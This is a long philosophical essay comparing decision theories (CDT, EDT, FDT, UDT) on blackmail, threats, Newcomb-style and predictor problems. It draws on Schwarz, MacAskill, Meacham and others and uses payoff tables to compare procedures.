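Suppose we define a threat as a proposal that its maker would not have sent to someone known to refuse such proposals. The researcher's demand qualifies, but so does the stranger's, because he has no reason to write to someone who never pays. A salesman also skips customers who never pay, and the driver in the desert leaves such travellers behind. Under a literal reading of this definition, almost every offer aimed at people likely to accept it counts as a threat.

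The definition of a threat needs to depend on the harm rather than the message. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes such a test for contract and constitutional law. A threat is *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened if no threat had been possible. Otherwise it is an uncontrived warning.

Elhauge's main example is Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress wanted the states to expand it and threatened to withdraw existing funds from any state that refused. This threat was contrived, because Congress preferred the existing programme to none and would not have cut those funds if it had been unable to make the threat. The Supreme Court struck the threat down but let Congress withhold *new* money from states that refused. Congress would not have given them that money without the expansion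 anyway.

By this test, the planted virus is a contrived threat and the accidental virus is not. Elhauge's argument for the distinction also fits these two cases. A law that stopped the stranger from selling his help would leave the virus in place and make both him and the agent worse off. A law that kept the researcher from profiting from his demand would remove his reason to plant a virus.

A single agent is in a weaker position than a court. A court that refuses to enforce payments obtained by contrived threats makes such threats less profitable for everyone who makes them. Suppose a blackmailer has bound himself to threaten all traders because most of them pay. He would not have released any virus if he couldn't make demands, so his threat is contrived. But he threatens even traders who are known to refuse, and one more refusal won't change that. The agent loses 150 by refusing, as the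 rule requires, and 100 by paying.

Another of Nozick's tests, which he used to explain why the law could ban blackmail, leads to the same mistake. As Wysocki (2024) describes it in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, an exchange is unproductive if, among other things, the payer would be better off had the other party had nothing to do with him. The agent would be better off without the researcher and worse off without the stranger, so the test distinguishes them. The mistake arises because the agent would also be better off without the blackmailer who threatens everyone.

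The test also has trouble with reward cases. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays after seeing tails would have been $100 richer if the predictor had never come, so at that point his request looks like an unproductive exchange. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay expects to gain $4,950 from meeting him. Whether the test counts his request as an offer therefore depends on whether the agent applies it before the toss or after seeing tails.

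We can avoid all these failures by defining a threat as a proposal where an agent known to refuse would do better on average, judged by its prior beliefs, than one known to accept. The researcher's demand is then a threat, because the refusing agent gets 0 and the accepting agent gets −100. The stranger's proposal is an offer, because the refusing agent gets −150 and the accepting agent gets −100. The definition also gives the right answer in the cases of the slave and the thief. But an updateless agent already makes this comparison, so "refuse threats" now just means "refuse when refusing is the better policy".

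Even this definition leaves some cases open, because there may be more than two policies to compare. Suppose the stranger would remove the virus for $10 million but asks for $100 million because he predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that pays does better than one that refuses every price, but it loses $90 million more than one known to refuse anything above $10 million. The same message is therefore an offer by the first comparison and a threat by the second. A reader of Nesov's post noted that someone who holds out for extreme terms may lose the trade to another customer. That can't happen here, because the stranger has only one customer, but he too could become known for never lowering his price.

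The definition also leaves unclear who counts as the refuser. Another reader mentions nineteenth-century railways that put uncomfortable benches in third class so that more passengers would buy second-class tickets. The railway would gain nothing from the bad benches if no passengers would pay to avoid them, but a single passenger known to refuse still gets a bad bench. The second-class ticket is therefore an offer to each passenger alone but a threat to all of them together. An agent whose choice matches that of many other passengers needs to know how many there are before it can decide whether to treat the ticket as an offer or a threat.

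### Is "blackmail" only a name for the answer?

Nesov suspects that something like this is true of the everyday concept, and that "blackmail" is how it feels from the inside when your mind has concluded that you shouldn't cooperate. On this view, you apply the label after your mind has solved a hard problem in a way you don't understand, so the rule "don't respond to blackmail" relies mostly on intuition to decide when to refuse. Zimmerman similarly objects to moral definitions of coercion, because people would have to settle the moral question that mattered before they could say whether a wage bargain was coercive.

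One of Nesov's readers replied that threats and offers do differ, because you want a threatener to choose someone else and a trader to choose you. This seems right, and it points to a fact about the situation that exists before you decide anything. The planted virus is less likely to reach an agent that would refuse, while the accidental virus is equally likely to arrive whether or not the agent would refuse.

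Later in the same discussion, Nesov made a similar guess. He suggested that a blackmailed agent accepts a loss in its current situation to make that situation less probable, while an agent in counterfactual mugging accepts a loss to improve its payoff in a different situation. A reader objected that the first description also fits a nuclear blackmailer, who commits himself to a ruinous war to make defiance less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer controls more than the probabilities, because he can still choose not to blackmail.

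We can define a threat, without first working out whether to pay, as a danger that refusers are less likely to face than payers. But a rule to refuse all such threats is sometimes wrong. In mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.11 per cent, the blackmailer threatens every payer and hardly any refusers. This fits the definition of a threat, but paying is the better policy. To correct the rule, we would have to add the sizes of the demand and the harm, and the rule would again become a comparison of policies.

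The rule also has trouble when the agent can't tell a threat from an offer. A reader of Nesov's post describes a blackmailer who claims to have discovered someone else's plot and offers to stop it for a fee. The researcher could do the same by planting his virus and posing as the stranger. Suppose that 40 per cent of the viruses a paying agent would meet are planted for it in this way, and the rest are accidents. Any given message is then more likely to be an honest offer, so an agent that treats it as one pays and loses 100. An agent that refuses meets only the accidents and loses 90 on average. Refusing is the better policy whenever more than a third of the viruses are planted.

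As a standard of what is right to do, the rule therefore adds nothing to choosing the best policy. It can still be a good shortcut for an agent with little time, which might do well by refusing to pay anyone who created a danger in order to be paid for removing it. Others can also predict such a habit more easily than a long calculation. But the rule needs exceptions for blackmailers who threaten regardless of the agent's policy, small demands backed by great harms, and planted viruses that look like accidents, and the agent has to compare policies to find those exceptions.

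## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

Comparing policies can lead an agent to accept a huge loss that it could have avoided for almost nothing. Schwarz objects to refusal on this ground in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because he would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane. The blackmailer has already made his threat, so you can no longer choose a life without it.

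In his example, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT may receive the threat. You are also certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage later blackmailers. FDT's advice still depends on how rare the blackmailer's mistakes are. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A refuser who is threatened anyway loses a million times what paying would have cost.

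### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a starker case with no blackmailer. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note telling you that she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

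CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left because the predictor sets up the harm only for people who would pay to avoid it. The agent refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail for the same reason.

| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before the prediction | Death with probability 1 in 10²⁴, otherwise no cost | Lose $100 |
| Judged after seeing the bomb | Certain death | Lose $100 |

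Going by the first row, Left is better for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. People accept a far greater risk of death when they drive across town to save $100.

The case is ambiguous about what the simulated person sees. Suppose the predictor shows the simulation an empty Left box. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The simulation takes the empty box, so the predictor leaves Left empty, and you pay $100 only if she makes her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. UDT and FDT agents facing the bomb would take Right, as a CDT agent would. The case is a problem for them only if the simulation also sees the bomb and the note.

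MacAskill thinks that taking Left violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world by saying that people are certain of whatever belongs to their evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

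But Guaranteed Payoffs rules out much more than choosing to burn to death. Under it, the agent in the virus case should pay, the traveller who has reached home should keep his money, and an agent looking at two full boxes should take both. Anyone who accepts the updateless argument in even one of these cases has rejected the principle. So the principle can't serve as a neutral test, and Schwarz says of his own example that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

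### How far to trust the examples

Without neutral premises, both sides rely heavily on people's intuitions about examples. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure. They suspect that the answers differ because of how the problems are described. Newcomb's problem emphasizes the visible money and the hitchhiker story the danger of dying in the desert, and a traveller who doesn't pay also betrays someone who saved his life. They see little reason to trust intuitions that change so easily.

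This argument can also work against them, because a critic can remove gratitude from the hitchhiker's story. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog does this in a 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep, then simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. His forecasts are 99.9 per cent accurate, and he wakes you only if he predicts that you would. Thirty years after you wake, FDT recommends cutting off the leg. Waking up corresponds to being rescued and cutting off the leg to paying the driver, except that nobody gains anything from the leg. If paying the driver seems right and cutting off the leg seems absurd, the hitchhiker's reasons for paying probably had more to do with honesty than with choosing a policy.

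The bomb may mislead people in the other direction. Hardly anyone who saw a live bomb would still believe that the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. If you value your life at $10 million and thought beforehand that there was more than one chance in 100,000 that the bomb would be there whatever you chose, taking Right is the better policy, even for an updateless agent. MacAskill's description rules out this doubt, but people may find it hard to set aside when they imagine the scene.

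### Good dispositions and rational acts

One can think that a refuser is lucky to be one and still think that he makes a mistake each time he refuses. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* illustrates this with a story adapted from Parfit. Everyone can see that Tom carries out his threats, however much this harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and makes this plain to everyone. Tom sees the change and leaves him alone. One day, because of a mental glitch, Tom threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and they both die.

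Taking the pill was a good decision, but the post argues that ignoring the last threat was still disastrously foolish, because a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts that come from it are irrational. The story also suggests that a payer who envies a refuser really wants the refuser's reputation together with the freedom to pay if a threat comes anyway. A reliable predictor makes this combination hard to get, but that doesn't make it wrong to want it.

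MacAskill draws the distinction in terms from moral philosophy. A theory can evaluate acts, characters, rules or ways of making decisions, and the best act may not follow the best rule or come from the best character. For example, the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so on his view the right act sometimes has worse consequences than an available alternative. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether FDT evaluates acts, agents or decision procedures.

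UDT fits Hooker's pattern closely, since it judges policies by their expected utility and acts by whether they belong to the best policy. This makes UDT coherent, but its coherence doesn't show that acts should be judged by the policy they belong to. Refusers do well on average, which supports the policy of refusing, but a critic like Schwarz can accept this and still advise someone who has already received the demand to pay.

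An agent can also reliably refuse without following FDT or UDT. Schwarz suggests changing what it wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, refusing is his best act even according to CDT. Stormy can foresee this, so she has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz would use the same approach to build a successful agent for a world like ours. He would make it follow CDT and care about others, and he thinks evolution may have done something similar.

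However, a proud agent refuses because it hates giving in, so it refuses even a blackmailer who would have threatened anyone. An updateless agent would pay him. Changing what an agent wants also leaves open whether refusing is rational for an agent that has no pride and only wants to lose as little as possible.

### Does refusing make the threat impossible?

Defenders of FDT can reply that the case their critics describe never happens. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no refuser ever gets a blackmail letter, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that events prove the refuser's reasoning correct.

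Schwarz finds this a strange way to evaluate an act. FDT recommends refusing because of situations in which nobody threatens the agent, so the agent has nothing to refuse. But in ordinary English, it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares talk about what would happen if FDT's output for this problem were "refuse", instead of what would happen if the agent refused. This would make the theory clearer, but it would also show that the theory evaluates an output rather than the act that the person with the letter wants to know about.

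A related complaint is that FDT agents wrongly believe they can control the past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT agents are no better off in a deterministic world, where they can perform only one act but still compare several imagined ones. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects this parallel, partly by quoting Schwarz. A CDT agent holds fixed only what its act doesn't cause, so it can imagine a different act without imagining that a mathematical function has a different output. An FDT agent always has to imagine the function giving an output it doesn't actually give.

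The appeal to impossibility fails once the blackmailer can make mistakes, because a refuser could then receive a letter, though rarely. Yudkowsky and Soares still recommend refusing when mistakes are rare enough, even to an agent that knows the blackmailer predicted wrongly. But their reason is now that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such decisions, which Joe could also have said about his pill.

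Soares and Fallenstein's idea that the agent might exist only as part of the forecast does better. In the bomb case, the predictor's simulation sees a bomb every time, while a real person who would take Left sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. Such a person who sees a bomb should be almost certain that she is the simulation. If a simulated fire hurts nobody, she can take Left and save the real person $100. The predictor's mistakes don't undermine this argument, because the odds already include them.

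This argument works only if the forecast contains someone who could wonder whether she is in the forecast or in the real world. The driver in the desert only looks at the hitchhiker's face, and a blackmailer might rely on records of how his victim has behaved before. The argument also doesn't help an agent that is certain it is the real one, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires.

The method of prediction also matters because it determines whether an FDT agent should refuse, and the letter may not reveal the method. MacAskill imagines a predictor for Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She doesn't run anything like the agent's decision function, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. In the same way, a Scottish FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who threatened Scots merely because Scots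 usually pay.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the result, but if it means the opposite, both calculators run the same algorithm. He thinks no fact about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. If he is right, FDT may give no definite answer even when a blackmailer has studied the agent closely.

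### What the agent would have committed itself to

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from commitment. CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to the act that FDT recommends before a problem with a predictor begins, if they had warning and a way to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. An agent that does so needs no foresight, contracts or patches.

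This argument holds even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, because a commitment can be worth making even though it will sometimes turn out badly. The unlucky agent facing the bomb can still take Right, so it is more like a gambler who has lost a bet but hasn't yet paid, and who knows that nobody will ever find out if he doesn't. A defender of taking Left might instead compare the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. That comparison fits less well because the gambler has no further choice to make.

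The weak point is the step from binding yourself to behaving as though you had. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who both defend CDT, reject this step. Burgess and Joyce accept that it can be rational to bind yourself to an act now and, if you haven't bound yourself, rational to do something else later. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice would endorse. The disagreement is partly about that word, but also about whether the value of being predictable can still justify an act after the prediction has gone wrong.

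An example from Meacham shows another risk in acting on the best plan. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best plan is to go and not drink. Meacham admits that his theory, which recommends whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to, implies that she should go. Similarly, an agent that expects to give in when it sees a live virus shouldn't publish its source code just because the best policy is to refuse.

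### Blaming the lack of a way to bind oneself

A defender of CDT can also blame the theory's losses on the agent's inability to make binding commitments. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended ordinary decision theory this way, using a case about an apple.

As Meacham retells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her better off, because one piece never makes the difference between accepting finitely many and infinitely many. She therefore accepts them all and ends with −9. If she could bind herself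 to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham turns their defence into a general rule, the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. Binding here means having an extra option that leads directly to the outcome a plan would have reached, rather than having a strong will.

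The principle excuses CDT in the original virus case, where an agent able to bind itself early enough would lose nothing, but not in retro blackmail, where the agent turns down an available patch that would bind it to refuse.

EDT does better by this standard. An EDT agent accepts the patch, because accepting is evidence that the researcher has predicted an agent who will refuse. Before any letter arrived in evidential blackmail, it would bind itself to ignore the letter. EDT's losses in all three cases are therefore excusable under the Binding Principle. Meacham finds the same difference between the two theories in Newcomb's problem when the prediction was made before the agent existed.

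Meacham rejects the principle because a case in which the agent can bind itself is different from one in which it can't. He compares the principle to a defence that some philosophers have made of CDT. In the story Death in Damascus, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting in that city. Under CDT, as soon as he settles on one city, the other looks safer. The defence is that the difficulty goes away if he can let a coin decide and Death can't predict the coin, because he would then have an even chance of surviving. But the man in the story has no such coin. Meacham says that it would also be useful to know everything, but a theory's bad results for people who don't know everything still count against it.

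He thinks the Binding Principle gets some of its appeal from a more modest claim, that if *no* theory could avoid a loss without a way to bind the agent, the loss would not count against any particular theory. This is plausible, but it doesn't help CDT, because Meacham's theory and UDT both avoid the loss to the researcher without any binding. Elga himself pointed out that the principle needs a restriction, because as stated it would also excuse absurd theories, such as a rule on which agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't.

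Meacham's argument removes one defense of CDT, but Schwarz doesn't think CDT needs defending here, because he doesn't find it counterintuitive that a rational person pays the blackmailer. Meacham says only that such losses count against ordinary decision theory, which might still be the best theory overall. He defends his own theory by arguing that its recommendations fit our intuitions. MacAskill's bomb case therefore counts against the evidential version of that theory, which would recommend taking Left.

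### Commitment without a new theory of choice

Someone could accept nearly everything Schwarz says and still be someone who refuses to pay. On this view, decision theory is about which act is best in the agent's current situation, and once the threat has arrived, the best act is to pay. Updateless theories are instead about which commitments are worth making before the agent knows what will happen. *Embedded Agency* comes close to this view when it describes UDT as recommending whatever your earlier self would have committed to.

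An agent could commit once to doing, in every later situation, whatever it would have been best to be committed to doing. If it keeps this commitment, it pays the driver, refuses the researcher and takes the box with the bomb, just as an updateless agent does. But it doesn't have to believe that it can change what the predictor did, or that refusing is the best act available. If it receives a threat by mistake, it can admit that it would do better to pay, and refuse anyway because it is committed.

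This makes refusal easier to understand, but it covers fewer cases than UDT does. Someone who sees the bomb without having made the general commitment has no commitment to keep and should take Right, whereas UDT recommends Left even to an agent that first hears of predictors when it reads the note. And if an agent judges the general commitment by its causal effects, the commitment won't cover a researcher who copied the agent's code before the agent committed.

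It is also unclear what would make the agent keep its commitment. Meacham observes that an agent that always follows ordinary decision theory can't carry out a plan that violates it. Something must therefore override the theory when the threat arrives. A patch can do this in a program, but a person facing the bomb would have only her resolve, and she could still ask why she should keep to it. If she would rather die than break her word, she is like the proud Donald, and CDT also recommends taking Left. If her only reason is that the commitment was worth making, she is relying on the step that Burgess and Joyce reject.

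## Can one procedure do best on all these problems?

Someone who thinks a threatened agent should pay can still ask which procedure leaves agents better off over the whole range of problems. One procedure *dominates* another on a class of problems if it does at least as well on every problem in the class and better on at least one. If one procedure dominated all its rivals, we could recommend it without knowing which problems an agent will face.

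### Dominance between acts and between procedures

Decision theorists usually apply the word "dominates" to acts. In their FAQ, lukeprog and crazy88 say that one act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. The post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* derives this argument for taking both boxes from the general principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

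Paying the researcher with the virus passes the same test. In millions of dollars:

| | Virus deployed | Virus not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | −100 | 0 |
| Refuse if threatened | −150 | 0 |

Paying is better in one column and equal in the other, so it weakly dominates refusing. But lukeprog and crazy88 warn that the dominance principle is uncontroversial only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state occurs. Someone who wants a coat is better off having stolen it whether or not the police charge him, since he has the coat either way. Stealing it still isn't clearly rational, because it makes the charge more likely. Similarly, being an agent that pays makes the virus more likely.

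We compare procedures by putting an agent that follows each one into the same problem, letting any predictor respond to what that agent would do, and comparing the results. We don't hold the state fixed across procedures. Against the researcher, the procedure that chooses the dominated act does better.

The results have to be averages, because luck can make a bad choice turn out well. The FAQ uses an example from Martin Peterson's textbook. In 1700 the king of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his and won, because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision turned out to be right, but it was still irrational because he had no good reason to expect victory.

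### What counts as winning

People who favour updateless theories often say that rational agents should win. In *Decision theory and "winning"*, lukeprog and crazy88 restate Joyce's defence of CDT as the claim that taking both boxes is the winning decision, even though agents who take one box are the winning type of agent.

They support the distinction with a medical case in which nearly everyone accepts it. A gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. But most chewers have the gene, so chewers as a group die much more often. If a non-chewer asked a chewer why his better choice hadn't left him healthier, the chewer could reply that his genes were worse.

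A payer who envies a refuser might give a similar answer, but adopting a different procedure would change the prediction about an agent, whereas it wouldn't change a person's genes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, builds his account of rationality on this difference. He proposes treating decision theories as a pharmacologist treats drugs, by asking what adopting each one causes. In his medical example, changing theories affects only how much pleasure the agent gets from smoking, while in Newcomb's problem it affects how much money she can expect. By this test, the refuser's advantage over the payer comes from the procedure and isn't just luck.

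Lukeprog and crazy88 judge decision theories by whether they win on each problem. CDT loses on Newcomb's problem, EDT loses on the chewing-gum problem (unless its defenders can explain away the correlation), both lose on Parfit's hitchhiker, and TDT loses on counterfactual mugging. Their list of such problems includes no blackmail problem, and the post on winning gives no rule for deciding which problems are fair tests. Their results therefore give a reason to look for a theory that does well in reward cases, but they don't show whether such a theory could also handle threats.

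### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers call the argument from results the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Everyone can foresee that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem will end up far richer than agents who take both. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, quoted in the post on winning, conclude that it is rational to follow a strategy that foreseeably does better on average.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Greene thinks they needn't have meant this as a complaint that the predictor has rigged the game against rational people, and that such a complaint would be false. The predictor looks for agents who will take one box, which Gibbard and Harper consider irrational on other grounds. A predictor who rewarded irrationality as such would pose a different problem.

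Greene's point also applies to blackmail. The researcher looks for agents that will pay, whatever their reasons. A responsive blackmailer leaves Schwarz's proud Donald alone, just as he would an updateless agent.

Frank Arntzenius replied in 2008 by turning the argument against EDT. In his example, the Yankees play a long series of baseball games against the Red Sox and win nine in ten. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her truthfully whether she will win.

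If Mary follows EDT and hears that she will win, she compares a gain of $2 with a gain of $1 and bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she compares a loss of $1 with a loss of $2 and again bets on the Red Sox. In ten typical games, she wins once and loses nine times, so she ends up $7 poorer:

2 − 9 × 1 = −7

If she follows CDT, she reasons that her bet can't affect the game and that the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning. She bets on them every time and gains $7:

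9 × 1 − 2 = 7

Here the causal theorist can use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against the evidential theorist. The calculation assumes that the causal Mary still uses the 90 per cent figure after hearing the prediction. But if she is sure that she will bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she can work out that the Red Sox will win, and under CDT she should then switch. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that foreknowledge of this general kind creates no new problems for CDT, though he thinks some old ones reappear in a new form.

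A defender of EDT could reply that we should compare only people who have heard the same announcement. Among those who hear that they will win, the ones who bet on the Red Sox gain more. This reply is fair, but defenders of CDT give a very similar one in Newcomb's problem, where they compare only agents who face boxes with the same contents. EDT's defenders need a reason to accept that kind of comparison here but reject it in Newcomb's problem.

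A UDT agent also makes $7. The only policies that always allow a true announcement are betting on the Yankees every time and betting on the Red Sox every time, and the agent chooses the Yankees. If it instead bet on the Yankees when told it will win and on the Red Sox when told it will lose, neither announcement could be true when the Red Sox are going to win. The reverse policy has the same defect when the Yankees are going to win.

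EDT's success in Newcomb's problem is therefore weak evidence for EDT itself. Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that cohesive and functional decision theory agree with EDT about that problem. They think David Lewis was right to accuse EDT of recommending that agents manage the news, but wrong about which case illustrates this.

CDT's defenders often say that agents who take two boxes never had a chance to get the million. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where this reply doesn't apply. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right three times out of four.

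The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes, so at least one contains $3. A CDT buyer must therefore think at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing the money. She values that box at $1.50 or more, so she buys one for $1. But the box she buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so on average it is worth 75 cents and she loses 25 cents. Any buyer could avoid this loss by buying nothing.

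### Scoring the procedures

The next table covers the main reward cases and the main kinds of blackmail. All the predictors are perfect. The figures for counterfactual mugging are averages taken before the coin toss.

| Procedure | Transparent Newcomb ($) | Counterfactual mugging ($) | Responsive blackmail ($ million) | Retro blackmail ($ million) | Blackmailer known to be unresponsive ($ million) |
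|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1,000 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Self-modified CDT | 1,000,000 | 4,950 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| EDT | 1,000 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| TDT | 1,000 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| UDT or FDT | 1,000,000 | 4,950 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| CDT with a "refuse all threats" clause | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −150 |

Self-modified CDT is a CDT agent that rewrote itself before the predictor began his work. In retro blackmail, it can't rewrite itself early enough. The agent in the last row follows CDT except that it refuses every demand backed by a threat of harm. The rule that makes it refuse must also forbid the agent from removing that rule. Otherwise the agent would delete the rule if it got the chance to rewrite itself in retro blackmail, for the same reason that a plain CDT agent declines the patch.

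UDT and FDT dominate every other procedure in the table on these five problems. Self-modified CDT comes closest, doing worse only in retro blackmail. EDT and TDT do well in retro blackmail because the agent decides about the patch before it has seen a threat. The refusal clause works against blackmailers who check how the agent would respond before they threaten it, but it gains nothing in the reward cases and costs an extra $50 million against a blackmailer who threatens everyone.

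However, the table isn't an independent test of UDT, since most of its problems come from people who were looking for cases where older theories fail. It also uses exact predictions and known odds, which make it easy to say which policy is best.

A single rule can handle rewards and threats together, but some plausible rules can't. In 1993, Gauthier retreated from his earlier view of dispositions to a more cautious one. On the later view, carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never adopted the plan. Greene notes that this rule still works for assurances but fails for threats.

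In the hitchhiker problem, the rescued traveller who pays is $999,000 better off than if he had never planned to pay, since the driver would have left him in the desert. The rule therefore lets him keep to his plan, and the driver rescues him. In the virus problem, an agent that planned to refuse but is threatened anyway loses 150 by refusing, and would have lost only 100 if it had never made the plan. The rule therefore tells it to give up the plan and pay. The researcher can foresee this, so he sends the threat.

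### Problems that pull in opposite directions

The last column of the table assumes that the agent knows what kind of blackmailer it faces. The following comparison, in millions of dollars, shows how much depends on this:

| Policy | Responsive blackmailer | Unresponsive blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every threat | −100 | −100 |
| Refuse every threat | 0 | −150 |
| Refuse the responsive, pay the unresponsive | 0 | −100 |

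If someone tells the agent which blackmailer it faces, and blackmailers don't choose their type in response to its policy, UDT selects the last policy. No policy does better in either column.

An agent that can't tell the two apart can't use the last policy, and neither of the others is best in both columns. UDT then chooses between them using its prior, as it did with the mixed population, and an agent whose prior favors the other one will do better in one of the columns.

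This is hardly a fault in UDT, because the agent lacks a piece of information and any procedure would do worse without it. Similarly, a homeowner who pays $100 to insure her house does worse than her uninsured neighbour if neither house burns down, but this doesn't show that she was wrong to buy insurance.

A harder case remains even if the agent knows everything. Suppose a blackmailer can't read source code but has found out which people pay the drivers who rescue them. He thinks these people are easy to blackmail, so he threatens all of them and nobody else. He demands $1.2 million and does $1.8 million of harm to anyone who refuses.

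With the earlier figures, a traveller gets the best result in the desert, $999,000, only if he would pay the driver. He gets the best result from the blackmailer, which is to hear nothing from him, only if he would *not* pay the driver. No procedure can achieve both. A UDT agent weighs the two. If a share s of those who pay drivers later meet this blackmailer, then a policy of paying the driver is worth

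999,000 − 1,200,000s

so the agent pays the driver as long as s is below about 83 per cent. It gets the best available average, but in one of the two problems it does worse than an agent with the opposite policy.

The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* describes how to construct a case like this for any two theories that recommend different acts in some situation. A predictor offers the agent a choice between two envelopes. The right one always contains $1,000. The left one contains $1 million if the agent would have followed the second theory's advice in the original situation, and is otherwise empty. An agent that follows the first theory can't get the million, whichever envelope it chooses.

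One reader of the post answered that the agent's choice in the original situation should depend on how likely it thinks it is to meet the predictor with the envelopes. Another blamed this kind of loss on the agent's lack of knowledge about how others will respond, rather than on its decision theory. Both replies explain how an agent could do well on average, but an agent that changed its behaviour in the original situation to please the predictor would do worse there.

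A defender of UDT might call the blackmailer who watches the desert unfair. A problem is *fair* here if its outcomes depend on what the agent does or would do in it, not on the procedure the agent uses to decide. Taken alone, the blackmail problem fails this test because whether the blackmailer makes the threat depends on how the agent treats drivers, which isn't part of its response to blackmail.

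But we could equally well describe the rescue and the blackmail as two stages of one larger problem. The larger problem is fair, because its outcomes depend only on what the agent would do within it, and UDT finds the best policy for it. So whether UDT has failed depends on whether we count the rescue and the blackmail as one problem or two.

A strict definition of a fair problem would also exclude cases that UDT's supporters want to keep. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails. If each side of the coin counts as a separate problem, the predictor on heads is unfair in the same way as the blackmailer. The case counts in UDT's favour only because we treat the whole coin toss as one problem.

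### A problem for every theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no decision theory does best on all problems, even among those with tight boundaries. For any given theory, XDT, Skalse shows how to build a problem on which it does worse than some other theory. The agent may take one of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it in this problem, and nothing if XDT permits taking it. The agent knows all this.

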